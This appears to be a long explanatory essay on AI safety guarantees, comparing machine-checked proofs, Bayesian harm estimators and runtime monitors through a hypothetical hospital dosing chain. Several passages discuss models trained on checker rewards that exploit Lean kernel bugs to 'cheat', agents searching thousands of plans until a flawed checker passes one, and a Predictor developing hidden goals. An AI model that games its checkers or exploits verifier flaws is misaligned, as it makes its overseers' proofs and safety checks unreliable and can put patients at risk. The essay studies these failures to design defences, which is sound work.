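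Rechecking a proof with the same kernel can miss a flaw that a different kernel would catch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers the order-dependent comparison. When the affected official versions rechecked the exported proof, they generated the same faulty induction rule again, whereas kernels that built the rule independently rejected the proof. The flaw dates back to at least version 4.28.0. Lean releases a new version about once a month, so the flaw was probably already there in March, when Stérin's search found nothing wrong with the official kernel. A clean result from one AI model is therefore fairly weak evidence that a kernel is sound, since a stronger model may find a flaw a few months later.

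### Honest proofs and untrusted ones

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors want them to be valid but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors deliberately try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three flaws that Selsam reported all require deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to developers who only process their own code.

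This is a substantial defence. In the terms of the earlier calculation, δ is the chance that the kernel has a soundness bug, and the conditional failure rate q is close to zero for honest proofs, because ordinary arguments almost never trigger one. Mathematicians proving theorems in Lean in 2026 had little reason to worry about these flaws. The false theorems that made news were demonstrations. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 essay, notes that Kumar used his in the launch of a company whose own checker has a machine-checked proof, and that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

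The repairs were fast and went beyond the reported bugs. The kernel now checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously installed without checking them. By default, it also rejects any number that takes up more than 128 megabytes. But fixing a flaw within an hour of the report does not show how long the flaw had existed, and the order-dependent comparison lasted through several releases.

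In the hospital's case, the AI system writes the proofs, and a checker is needed because nobody wants to trust those proofs without checking them. The Lean manual recommends comparator with external checkers for high-risk situations, including "unaligned AI", proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards.

An AI system may exploit a flaw in the kernel without anyone intending it. Developers increasingly train models to prove theorems by rewarding them whenever the checker accepts a proof. Some of the training statements may be false, or too hard for the model to prove. A model can earn the reward for a false statement only by exploiting a flaw in the checker, so training would strengthen any behaviour that finds one. If an AI system is trained this way, q could be close to 1 for exactly those doses that have no valid proof.

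*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two authors, who sign as Max and Thomas, on whether someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof within a year that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. Max, who bets that this will happen, argues that this form of training consistently produces models that cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the bugs it reported or came across some of them when models cheated in training.

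Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, the programs that run inside Lean files. He agrees that AI systems will find more soundness bugs and will cheat, but he expects people to catch them in time. An attack on the kernel has to pass through comparator's exported file, which contains data and no running code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways. Tricks also tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof in ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

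His defence works best when experts have a reason to look. They examine a disproof of a famous conjecture within hours, but are not drawn to a certificate for one patient's infusion rate, and the chain issues 100,000 of those. Large AI-written proofs are already too long for anyone to read comfortably. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic set Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, largely without supervision, and the final theorem depends on 29,511 others, all of which the team rechecked. Human readers can sample only a small part of a proof that long, so most of the assurance has to come from the checkers.

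### A contradiction in the theory itself

All the Lean kernels implement the same logical theory. If its rules allowed a proof of False, every correct kernel would accept that proof. The flaw might also affect Rocq, since *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes Lean's theory as quite similar to Rocq's. Proofs that didn't exploit the flaw would probably survive in some form, but logicians would have to repair the theory before any kernel could reliably recheck them.

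As Kang and Kim point out, logicians have long studied this kind of assumption, and nobody attributed the 2026 Lean bugs to an inconsistency in the theory. De Moura's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian, classifies the Collatz flaw as an implementation bug.

People have studied the theory on paper more thoroughly than the exact theory that Lean runs. Thomas would like Lean to have a type theory that someone can write down in full, and complains that the current one is partly defined by "whatever the kernel accepts". This may also help explain why separately written kernels agree on a mistake, since a programmer unsure of a rule is likely to copy what the official kernel does.

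In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro is working to close this gap by formalizing the theory and proving, in Lean, that a kernel follows it. The work has already exposed one soundness bug. Inductive types, which Kumar exploited, are among the last parts of the theory not yet formalized.

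## Why the errors of probabilistic estimators add up, and when they do not

A hospital that relied on an estimator instead of proofs would not be exposed to errors in a proof checker. But an estimate that is too low can put a harmful dose below the guardrail's threshold. A harmful dose can also pass when the estimate is correct, because any threshold above zero permits some risk.

### The risk a threshold permits

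The simulations in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* show what happens when the estimates are right. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action paid a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the best-paying actions were also the most dangerous. One guardrail in the comparison had access to the true probability of an explosion, which no real guardrail would have. With a low enough threshold the agent almost never died. With a threshold of 10% it died often, although the guardrail had made no mistakes. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 steps is

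1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%

A long deployment therefore needs an error budget. The hospital decides how much total risk it will accept and divides that among the doses. If it accepts a 1% chance of any overdose in N doses, a threshold of 1%/N is low enough even if the doses are correlated, because the chance of any overdose is never more than the sum of the risks of each dose. For 25 actions the threshold is 0.04%, and for 100,000 doses it is one in 10 million. A hospital with no planned end date can allow half the budget in the first year, a quarter in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 1%. It can also add up the estimated risk of every dose it gives and stop when the sum reaches 1%.

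When thresholds are this low, a small doubt is enough to block almost any dose. Suppose the estimator gives a weight of 0.1% to a theory under which some dose has a 1% chance of doing harm. The estimated chance of harm is then at least one in 100,000, which is 100 times a threshold of one in 10 million. The hospital has to accept more risk, give fewer doses or collect evidence that rules the theory out.

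### Why good average calibration can miss a single patient

The budget works only if the estimates are good. The usual test is calibration. An estimator is calibrated if about 1% of the doses it rates at a 1% risk cause harm, about 2% of those it rates at 2% do, and so on. Calibration helps predict totals. If the doses that pass have an average estimated risk of one in a million, and the estimator is calibrated on those doses, the hospital can expect 0.1 overdoses in 100,000 of them.

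Calibration guarantees much less about any one patient. Suppose a standard dose would harm one patient in 1,000, and the estimator returns 0.1% for everybody. The estimator is perfectly calibrated, but it gives Patient C the same estimate as Patient A, and a threshold of 0.2% would allow every dose.

Less crude estimators can have the same weakness. In the explosion simulations, one guardrail still overestimated the probability of harm fairly often when it considered only the most plausible theories. But its estimate was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions, where they did little good.

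Calibration also depends on which queries people ask. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies a network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the answer an exact calculation over all the theories would give. The paper counts a query as a failure if the network assigns near-certainty to its answer and the exact calculation does not. If the network converges to the posterior on the queries it typically receives, such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The paper adds that a network with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries. In a hospital, a rare query might be about a patient on an unusual combination of drugs.

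### A bound that holds at every step

The main theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* is about individual actions, and it doesn't rely on calibration.

The guardrail starts from a list of theories, possibly infinite. Each theory has a prior weight and gives probabilities for what people will observe and for whether an action does harm. Bayes' rule then increases the weight of theories that predict the data well. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, rather than averaging over the theories. To decide which are plausible, it ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

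Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

at every time step and for every action that anyone might propose.

The proof tracks the weight of the true theory, which tends to rise because the data come from that theory. Misleading data can lower the weight for a while, but the expected value of 1/weight never rises. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, 1/weight therefore has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. With δ at 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value. If it never falls that far, the theory stays on the plausible list, and the highest estimate on that list can't be lower than the true theory's own.

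The probability δ covers the whole deployment. The hospital accepts it once, as it accepts the 1% chance that the clearance rule is false, and it doesn't grow with the number of doses. The risk that the threshold permits does grow. If the guardrail blocks every action whose highest plausible estimate is above C, the chance of any harm in N actions is at most

δ + N × C

With δ at 0.5% and 100,000 doses, C has to be one in 20 million to keep the total at 1%. The claim that an estimator's risk grows with each query is therefore true of C but not of δ, at least for this guardrail.

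### What the bound assumes

The most important premise is that the true theory is on the list and starts with some weight. The designer also needs a lower limit for that weight, because α depends on it. If the true theory starts with one millionth of the weight and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail must then consider extremely implausible theories, some of which will predict harm from almost anything. In the simulations, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little.

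Those simulations had only 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to check them all. For a realistic problem, finding the plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior, which is already hard.

If the true theory is missing, more data may not help. The paper proves this with a fair coin and two theories. Heads come up 60% of the time under the first theory and 40% under the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 12 ahead, the odds are about 130 to 1 for a false theory. Tails will eventually be 12 ahead, making the odds just as strong for the other false theory, and the weights will keep swinging between the two forever.

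*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on the theorem, argues that nobody can check this premise independently. Confirming that some theory on the list describes the world well enough to predict harm would require solving the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The essay adds that if the premise is false, the bound provides no assurance.

Every estimate depends on this premise, so it is a shared assumption like the clearance rule. But the essay somewhat overstates the circularity. A certificate depends on its one model being right, whereas the theorem requires only one right theory on a list that may be enormous, and nobody has to know which one. The theorem is stricter in that this theory must get all the probabilities exactly right, while a certificate's model can be loose, as "at least 4 litres an hour" is. The paper lists a version of the theorem for partial theories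 as an open problem. Which premise is more likely to hold probably depends on the application.

A list of theories that omits the true one can still be useful. If the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts ordinary hospital records may not best predict overdoses.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

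In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and its errors might be systematically harmful. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this risk for a network they call the Predictor. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a named harm by more than a set amount.

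The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of that harm too much over the whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. The comparison is with a system that never answers. The theorem then says:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, the paper sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

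The hospital trains one Predictor and uses it for every dose, so this chance doesn't grow with the number of doses either. The proof is only a few lines of algebra, and the safety assurance depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small.

The paper argues that R_shell should be small because serious harm needs many wrong answers that fit together. In its example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each, so the guardrail would have to wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If the chance of each error were 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper says that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That figure deserves very little weight, because a network doesn't make 10,000 separate choices. One learned habit, such as rating flattering replies as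 harmless, could produce all the errors together. R_shell could then be vastly larger than the example suggests, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has established its size for a specific scenario.

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training points towards harm, so training would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad rather than proving one. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

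The theorem also measures danger using the posterior's predictions. If the hospital's records contain nothing about the second drug, the posterior may assign a low risk to Patient C's dose, and a Predictor that copies the posterior perfectly counts as safe. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says the argument doesn't cover "one-off honest mistakes" or deliberate misuse. The result is about whether the Predictor develops its own goals, and the overdoses in the hospital example can happen without any.

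Even with an honest posterior, the total error across answers must be limited. Bengio and colleagues point out that many answers could each pass the guardrail but together raise the risk too far, so they separately assume that the posterior is safe over the whole deployment. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing the permitted increase in risk among the answers, much as the hospital divides its 1% among the doses.

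### Errors with a common source

An estimator's everyday errors can also share a cause. If the training data include no patients who took both drugs, the estimate will probably be too low for every such patient. A bad prior can also cause shared errors, as can a change in conditions, such as a new drug that works unlike anything in the records.

The records may be misleading. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. As long as staff record every injury, the two fit the data equally well. If the night staff miss some overdoses, the theory that predicts recorded harm fits better, and an estimator that relies on it will underestimate the risk for every patient treated at night.

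A real estimator is therefore likely to have both shared and independent errors. Suppose the expected rate for the estimator chain is still one overdose in 100,000 doses, but half of that comes from a possible blind spot and half from independent errors. There is a 0.5% chance that the blind spot exists, and if it does, the estimator wrongly clears one dose in 1,000. Over 100,000 doses, the chance of at least one overdose falls from 63% to about 40%, but there is now a 0.5% chance of about 100 overdoses. If the blind spot accounted for all the errors, the two chains could have exactly the same risk profile.

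It is hard to say how large the shared part is in practice. The best measurements compare different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
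|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs across 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated. The guessing baseline probably makes the leaderboard results look a little more striking than they are, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others.

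When models make the same errors, consulting more of them helps less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably show which one.

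Probability estimates show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but that applies to humans too.

These studies don't provide a figure for the hospital's calculation. Kim and colleagues compared different models on the same question, whereas the hospital needs to know whether one model that is wrong about Patient C is also likely to be wrong about the next patient. The 60% also applies only to cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that errors are independent. If models from different companies share so many mistakes,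 one network's answers to repeated queries probably share at least as many.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a language model that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again when asked again, and that other models tend to accept it too. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight models acting as judges. The paper assumes that each answer has its own probability of passing a single check. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict helps if that probability is low for a wrong answer. A bad dose with a 10% chance of passing one check has a 2.8% chance of passing a majority of three. But if it has a 70% chance of passing one check, the chance rises to 78% for a majority of three and 90% for a majority of nine.

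Repeated voting therefore removes occasional slips but reinforces systematic mistakes. Whether it helps overall depends on how much it also helps the judge accept good answers. Iyengar found that extra votes could make acceptances less reliable on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Searching until something passes

So far, the hospital has asked about one dose at a time. An AI agent could instead propose thousands of plans until one passes. Suppose every plan it tries is harmful and the checker wrongly clears each one with an independent probability β. As in the earlier calculation with certified options, the chance that at least one of k plans passes is

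1 − (1 − β)^k

If β is 0.0001 and k is 10,000, the chance that the checker clears at least one harmful plan is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, even though it catches 99.99% of them. The error budget therefore has to cover every plan the agent proposes, including those it never carries out. To keep the chance at 1% over 10,000 attempts, β has to be about one in a million.

A plan that passes after many rejections also deserves less trust than one that passes immediately. Let w be the share of proposed plans that are harmful and r the share of all plans that pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing plans that are harmful is

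w × β / r

If half the plans are safe and the checker passes those, the result is 0.0001. If almost none are safe and only one plan in 10,000 passes, the result is close to 1. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this reasoning to maths problems and reports that accepted answers were more often wrong when a model needed more attempts to get one accepted. A guardrail that treats each query separately misses this warning because it doesn't take into account the 9,999 similar plans it has just rejected.

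Attempts in a real search are not independent draws. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied programs that mark a model's answers during training, and found that each bug let through a recognisable family of wrong answers. A simple search over answer templates and a small learning program both found these families and ended up with high marks but few correct answers. If an agent tries plans blindly, clustering can make a success less likely than the formula suggests, since 10,000 similar plans may all fail together. But an agent that learns from each result can find a cluster much sooner and then keep using it.

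An exact version of the Bayesian guardrail would resist this kind of search. Its bound covers every possible action at once, so if the bound holds, no number of attempts will find an action that passes the guardrail but has a true risk above the threshold. A neural network that only approximates the guardrail doesn't have this protection. The paper that proves the bound lists how to keep an agent from learning the estimator's loopholes as an open problem.

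Search can also select for errors in the assumptions behind a proof. The earlier calculation with certified options assumed that harmful ones score best when the world model is wrong, and treatment plans show how this can happen. Suppose the AI system writes 10,000 treatment plans, discards those it can't prove safe and picks the one it predicts will relieve pain fastest, based on the records of past patients. In those records, patients who also took the second drug felt better sooner because their bodies cleared the first drug more slowly. The system will therefore tend to prescribe both drugs. Its world model doesn't include the interaction, so it can still prove these plans safe, even though the model is wrong about them.

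This needs only a score that responds to a real-world factor that the safety model omits. If the system had predicted pain relief from the same world model, it would have had no reason to prefer or avoid the second drug.

The arithmetic still favours the proof in one respect. If the world model is right, no amount of search finds a harmful plan with a valid proof. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being wrong and, if it is, one harmful plan in 10,000 is provable. The chances of finding one are then:

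| Plans tried | Estimator with independent errors | Proof with a 1% chance of a false model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |

The proof column levels off at the probability that the world model is false. The estimator column would level off too if its errors depended on a blind spot that might not exist. The comparison also uses the same β, one harmful plan in 10,000, for both columns, but a false world model could easily allow a much higher rate.

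### Doubt about a particular case

Much of the contrast between proofs and estimators therefore depends on how the errors arise. Both can rely on an assumption that affects every answer, and search can exploit errors in both. But an estimator's answers can reflect different levels of certainty for different patients, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no certificate.

Suppose the estimator assigns a 5% weight to the theory that the second drug halves clearance. Under that theory, Patient C's dose would almost certainly cause an overdose, so C's estimated risk is about 5%. The theory adds almost nothing to the estimates for Patients A and B, whose doses are safe even if it is true. The guardrail blocks C's dose, and a doctor can order a blood test. A doctor could not tell from the three certificates that C is the patient to test.

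The estimator can do this only if some theory includes the interaction. If none does, its estimate for C may be wrong but as reassuring as its estimate for A. A hospital could also use several world models to prove a bound on the probability of an overdose, which Dalrymple and colleagues would count as a guarantee, and that bound could differ between patients. The plain certificate for C establishes only that the dose is safe if every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour. The pharmacologists may have been almost sure of that rule for most patients and much less sure for anyone taking a second drug, but the certificate cannot record that difference.

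## Ways to reduce or spread the shared risk

If there is a 1% chance that the hospital chain's clearance rule is false, the expected number of overdoses is δ × q × N = 0.01 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1. The chain can reduce this number by lowering the chance δ that the rule is false, the chance q that a dose then does harm, or the number N of doses it gives before someone notices. Most methods mainly lower one of these, and none works against every kind of false premise.

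### Tracking which premises each proof uses

Software can list the rules that a machine-checked proof relies on. The list reduces risk only if people act on it. If the chain certifies ten drugs under ten clearance rules and one rule turns out to be false, the lists show which pumps to stop, and stopping them lowers N. The lists also show which rules are worth testing, and testing lowers δ if people correct the errors they find.

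*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent plays an unfamiliar computer game, writes down the rules it infers, and proves theorems about those rules in Lean. In one test, the researchers set the move budget on two puzzle levels one unit too low to win. The system proved the levels unwinnable in all six runs, but in two runs it overestimated the budget a player would need, at 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. Both proofs were valid, but each relied on a learned rule that excluded moves the game allows. When the researchers told the agent only that a win was possible with a smaller budget, it found the faulty rule in each case and proved a correct figure.

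The team then planted errors. For each one, they took a model that agreed with the game, made one rule false, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model, a valid proof based on it and access to the game. Claude had to find a move whose result contradicted the faulty rule; naming the rule didn't count. There were 14 planted errors on the easier level and seven on the harder one, with three runs for each. Claude could make 50 moves per run on the easier level and 5,000 on the harder one.

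| What Claude received | Found a contradiction, easier level | Found a contradiction, harder level |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the evidence for each | 16 of 42 runs | 1 of 21 runs |
| The same, plus a list of the rules the proof used | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The name of the faulty rule | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |
| (Random moves, without Claude) | 12 of 42 | 0 of 21 |

On the easier level, giving Claude the list helped almost as much as naming the faulty rule. The list also prevented false alarms. In 12 runs with no planted error, Claude raised none with the list and averaged one every three runs without it. On the harder level, the differences are too small to mean much. In a separate comparison on that level, Claude succeeded in 8 of 42 runs with the list and 5 of 42 without it.

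Even when Claude knew which rule was false, it usually failed on the harder level. Someone who suspects a premise still has to find a case where it doesn't hold. A pharmacologist who doubts the clearance rule has to think of testing a patient on the second drug. The list for Patient C's certificate doesn't help with this, because it contains the same rule as every other patient's list.

The experiment also suited the method, since every planted error was in a written rule and changed the budget that the proof was about. A list of premises contains only what somebody wrote down. It would have included the clearance rule but nothing about the cache, because the machine models that Spectre defeated did not include it.

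### Independent versions that make the same mistakes

Another approach is to have separate teams do the same job and rely on them not making the same mistake, as with the separately written Lean kernels. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this multiplication for a self-driving car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, provided the failures are independent.

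*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition for software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million more, and their answers were checked against those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

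Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students from different universities shared mistakes too. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

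A second version still helped a great deal. According to the published counts, a randomly chosen program failed about 700 times in the million tests, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. So if one right answer out of two is enough, a pair failed less than a fiftieth as often as a single program, but about 36 times as often as it would have with independent failures.

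Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not apply to others. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

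The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. Since different language models often choose the same wrong answer, 27 programs from one model may well share more mistakes than the 27 programs written by students did.

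### A channel that might be perfect

Engineers can multiply probabilities more safely if one of two components might have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this idea from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, where two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults.

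Call the main system A and the backup B. A demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. A fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and B has some fault with probability p_B. The reactor fails to shut down only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid because B either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the demand. Once the assessor knows p_A and p_B, seeing A fail on a particular demand gives no evidence about whether B has a fault. The bound holds even in the worst case, where a faulty B fails every time A does.

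The same argument doesn't work for two ordinary systems. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and neither fails on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. They fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as you would get by multiplying their failure rates, because each fails only on hard demands, where the other is also more likely to fail.

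The result holds only if either system can make the plant safe by itself and the two share almost no equipment. "Perfect" also has to mean that B never fails in use. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof doesn't establish this, because its specification could be wrong. p_B therefore has to include doubt about the specification.

In practice assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and one worry can raise both estimates. If A fails in testing, for example, an assessor may wonder whether the designers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that would defeat both. The approximate bound becomes

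C + P_A × P_B

where the capitals stand for the assessor's own estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, for a total of 2 in 100,000. If both systems improved to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, extended the analysis to assessors whose beliefs about the two systems are linked.

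One of Littlewood and Rushby's examples shows how a shared mistake can defeat a backup. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device could have warned of low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. Both problems came from the same mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health.

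#### Pairing a proof with an estimator

The hospital could pair its proofs with an estimator and give a dose only if it passes both checks. Suppose the estimator misses one harmful dose in 100, and the proof checker has a 1% chance of being faulty. A bug in the checker doesn't affect how well the estimator reads a patient's record, so it is reasonable to multiply the two probabilities. If the world model and specification are right, at most one harmful proposal in 10,000 gets past both.

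A false world model differs from a fault in the backup at Sizewell, which doesn't make the reactor overheat or the main system work less well. The second drug makes the clearance rule false and also causes the overdoses, and its patients may be unlike any the estimator has seen. It's therefore better to use the earlier figures, in which 100 of the 100,000 certified doses do harm if the rule is false. If the estimator still catches 99% of them, one gets through on average, which cuts q by a factor of 100. The overall expected number of overdoses falls from 1 to 0.01, and the chance of at least one falls from 1% to 0.63%.

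If the estimator calculates its risks from the same world model, it will pass all 100, and the pair will be no safer than the proof alone. A separately trained estimator has the same weakness if its records include no patients on the second drug. The overlap can also be partial. If the proof and the estimator share a blind spot in 30% of the cases where the rule is false, the expected number of overdoses is about 0.31. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared blind spot, so making the estimator more accurate elsewhere would make little difference.

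A drawback of the second check is that either system can wrongly block a dose for a patient who needs the drug.

### Checking the model while the system runs

The proof and the estimator both check a dose before the patient receives it. The chain can also include a monitor that checks what happens afterwards and switches to something safer if the model's predictions fail. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose monitors that hand control to a trusted backup or shut the system down when observations contradict the world model.

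Staff can test the model's prediction for the pumps. If every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour, a patient on R milligrams an hour who starts below R/4 milligrams per litre stays below it. Patient C receives 35 milligrams an hour, so the limit is 8.75 milligrams per litre. After the second drug, C's level rises from 7 and passes 8.75 in about 2.9 hours and the cap of 10 in about 5.6. Blood tests every two hours, with immediate results, would give staff at least 40 minutes to act before the level reaches the cap.

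The same check also flags Patient B, who is in no danger. B receives 20 milligrams an hour, so the predicted limit is 5, but B's level rises past that to 8. In the earlier example, the rule is wrong about ten patients for every one who has an overdose. The chain can therefore often learn that the rule is false from a patient who is unharmed.

This makes even partial monitoring valuable. Suppose staff test one patient in ten, and the first warning stops every pump. If the rule is false, a warning comes about once in 1,000 doses. Untested patients suffer an average of 0.9 overdoses before the first warning, compared with 100 if nobody checks. Monitoring therefore reduces N from 100,000 to about 1,000.

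*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that generates runtime monitors from a verified model, together with a proof that the monitors are correct. The monitors check an unverified controller's decisions and whether the physical system is moving as the model allows. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

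A monitor is useful even to someone who believes the guarantee, though critics have argued otherwise. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The monitor also uses measurements that the proof did not, so the two fail in different circumstances.

The fallback must not depend on the premise that has just failed. A pump rate of 20 milligrams an hour is a reasonable fallback here because it is safe even for someone who clears only 2 litres. Stopping the drug avoids the overdose but may harm a patient who needs it. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also mention a design that requires proving only that a simple backup controller could still recover the system over the next couple of steps. This is easier to prove than long-term safety, but it requires a state from which recovery is possible.

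Monitors miss anything that no sensor measures. Before Spectre, for example, no ordinary monitor checked the cache for secrets. Monitors are also too late if the first harmful action is irreversible and happens faster than they can respond. They can raise false alarms too. Pan and colleagues tested the game rules that their system had learned. After they changed one game so that each click altered 110 or 146 squares instead of 38, all 4,031 moves contradicted the old rules. But in another game that hadn't changed, the rules wrongly rejected between 0.05% and 0.53% of valid moves on screens the agent had never seen. Similar rates in the hospital would mean 50 to 530 false alarms in 100,000 doses. If each one stopped every pump, staff would soon require several alarms before acting, which would delay the response to a real one.

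### Proofs that hold in several models

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to cover a set of world models instead of one. If the AI system has to prove a dose safe in every model in the set, the guarantee fails only if all the models are wrong, which lowers δ.

If the chain adds a model in which a patient may clear as little as 2 litres an hour, the highest rate that is safe in both models falls from 40 milligrams an hour to 20. Patient B's dose still qualifies, but Patient C's no longer does. Patient A's 30 milligrams an hour is also ruled out, although it is safe. Each model the chain adds can rule out doses that patients need, and a model in which some patients clear nothing would rule out every continuous infusion.

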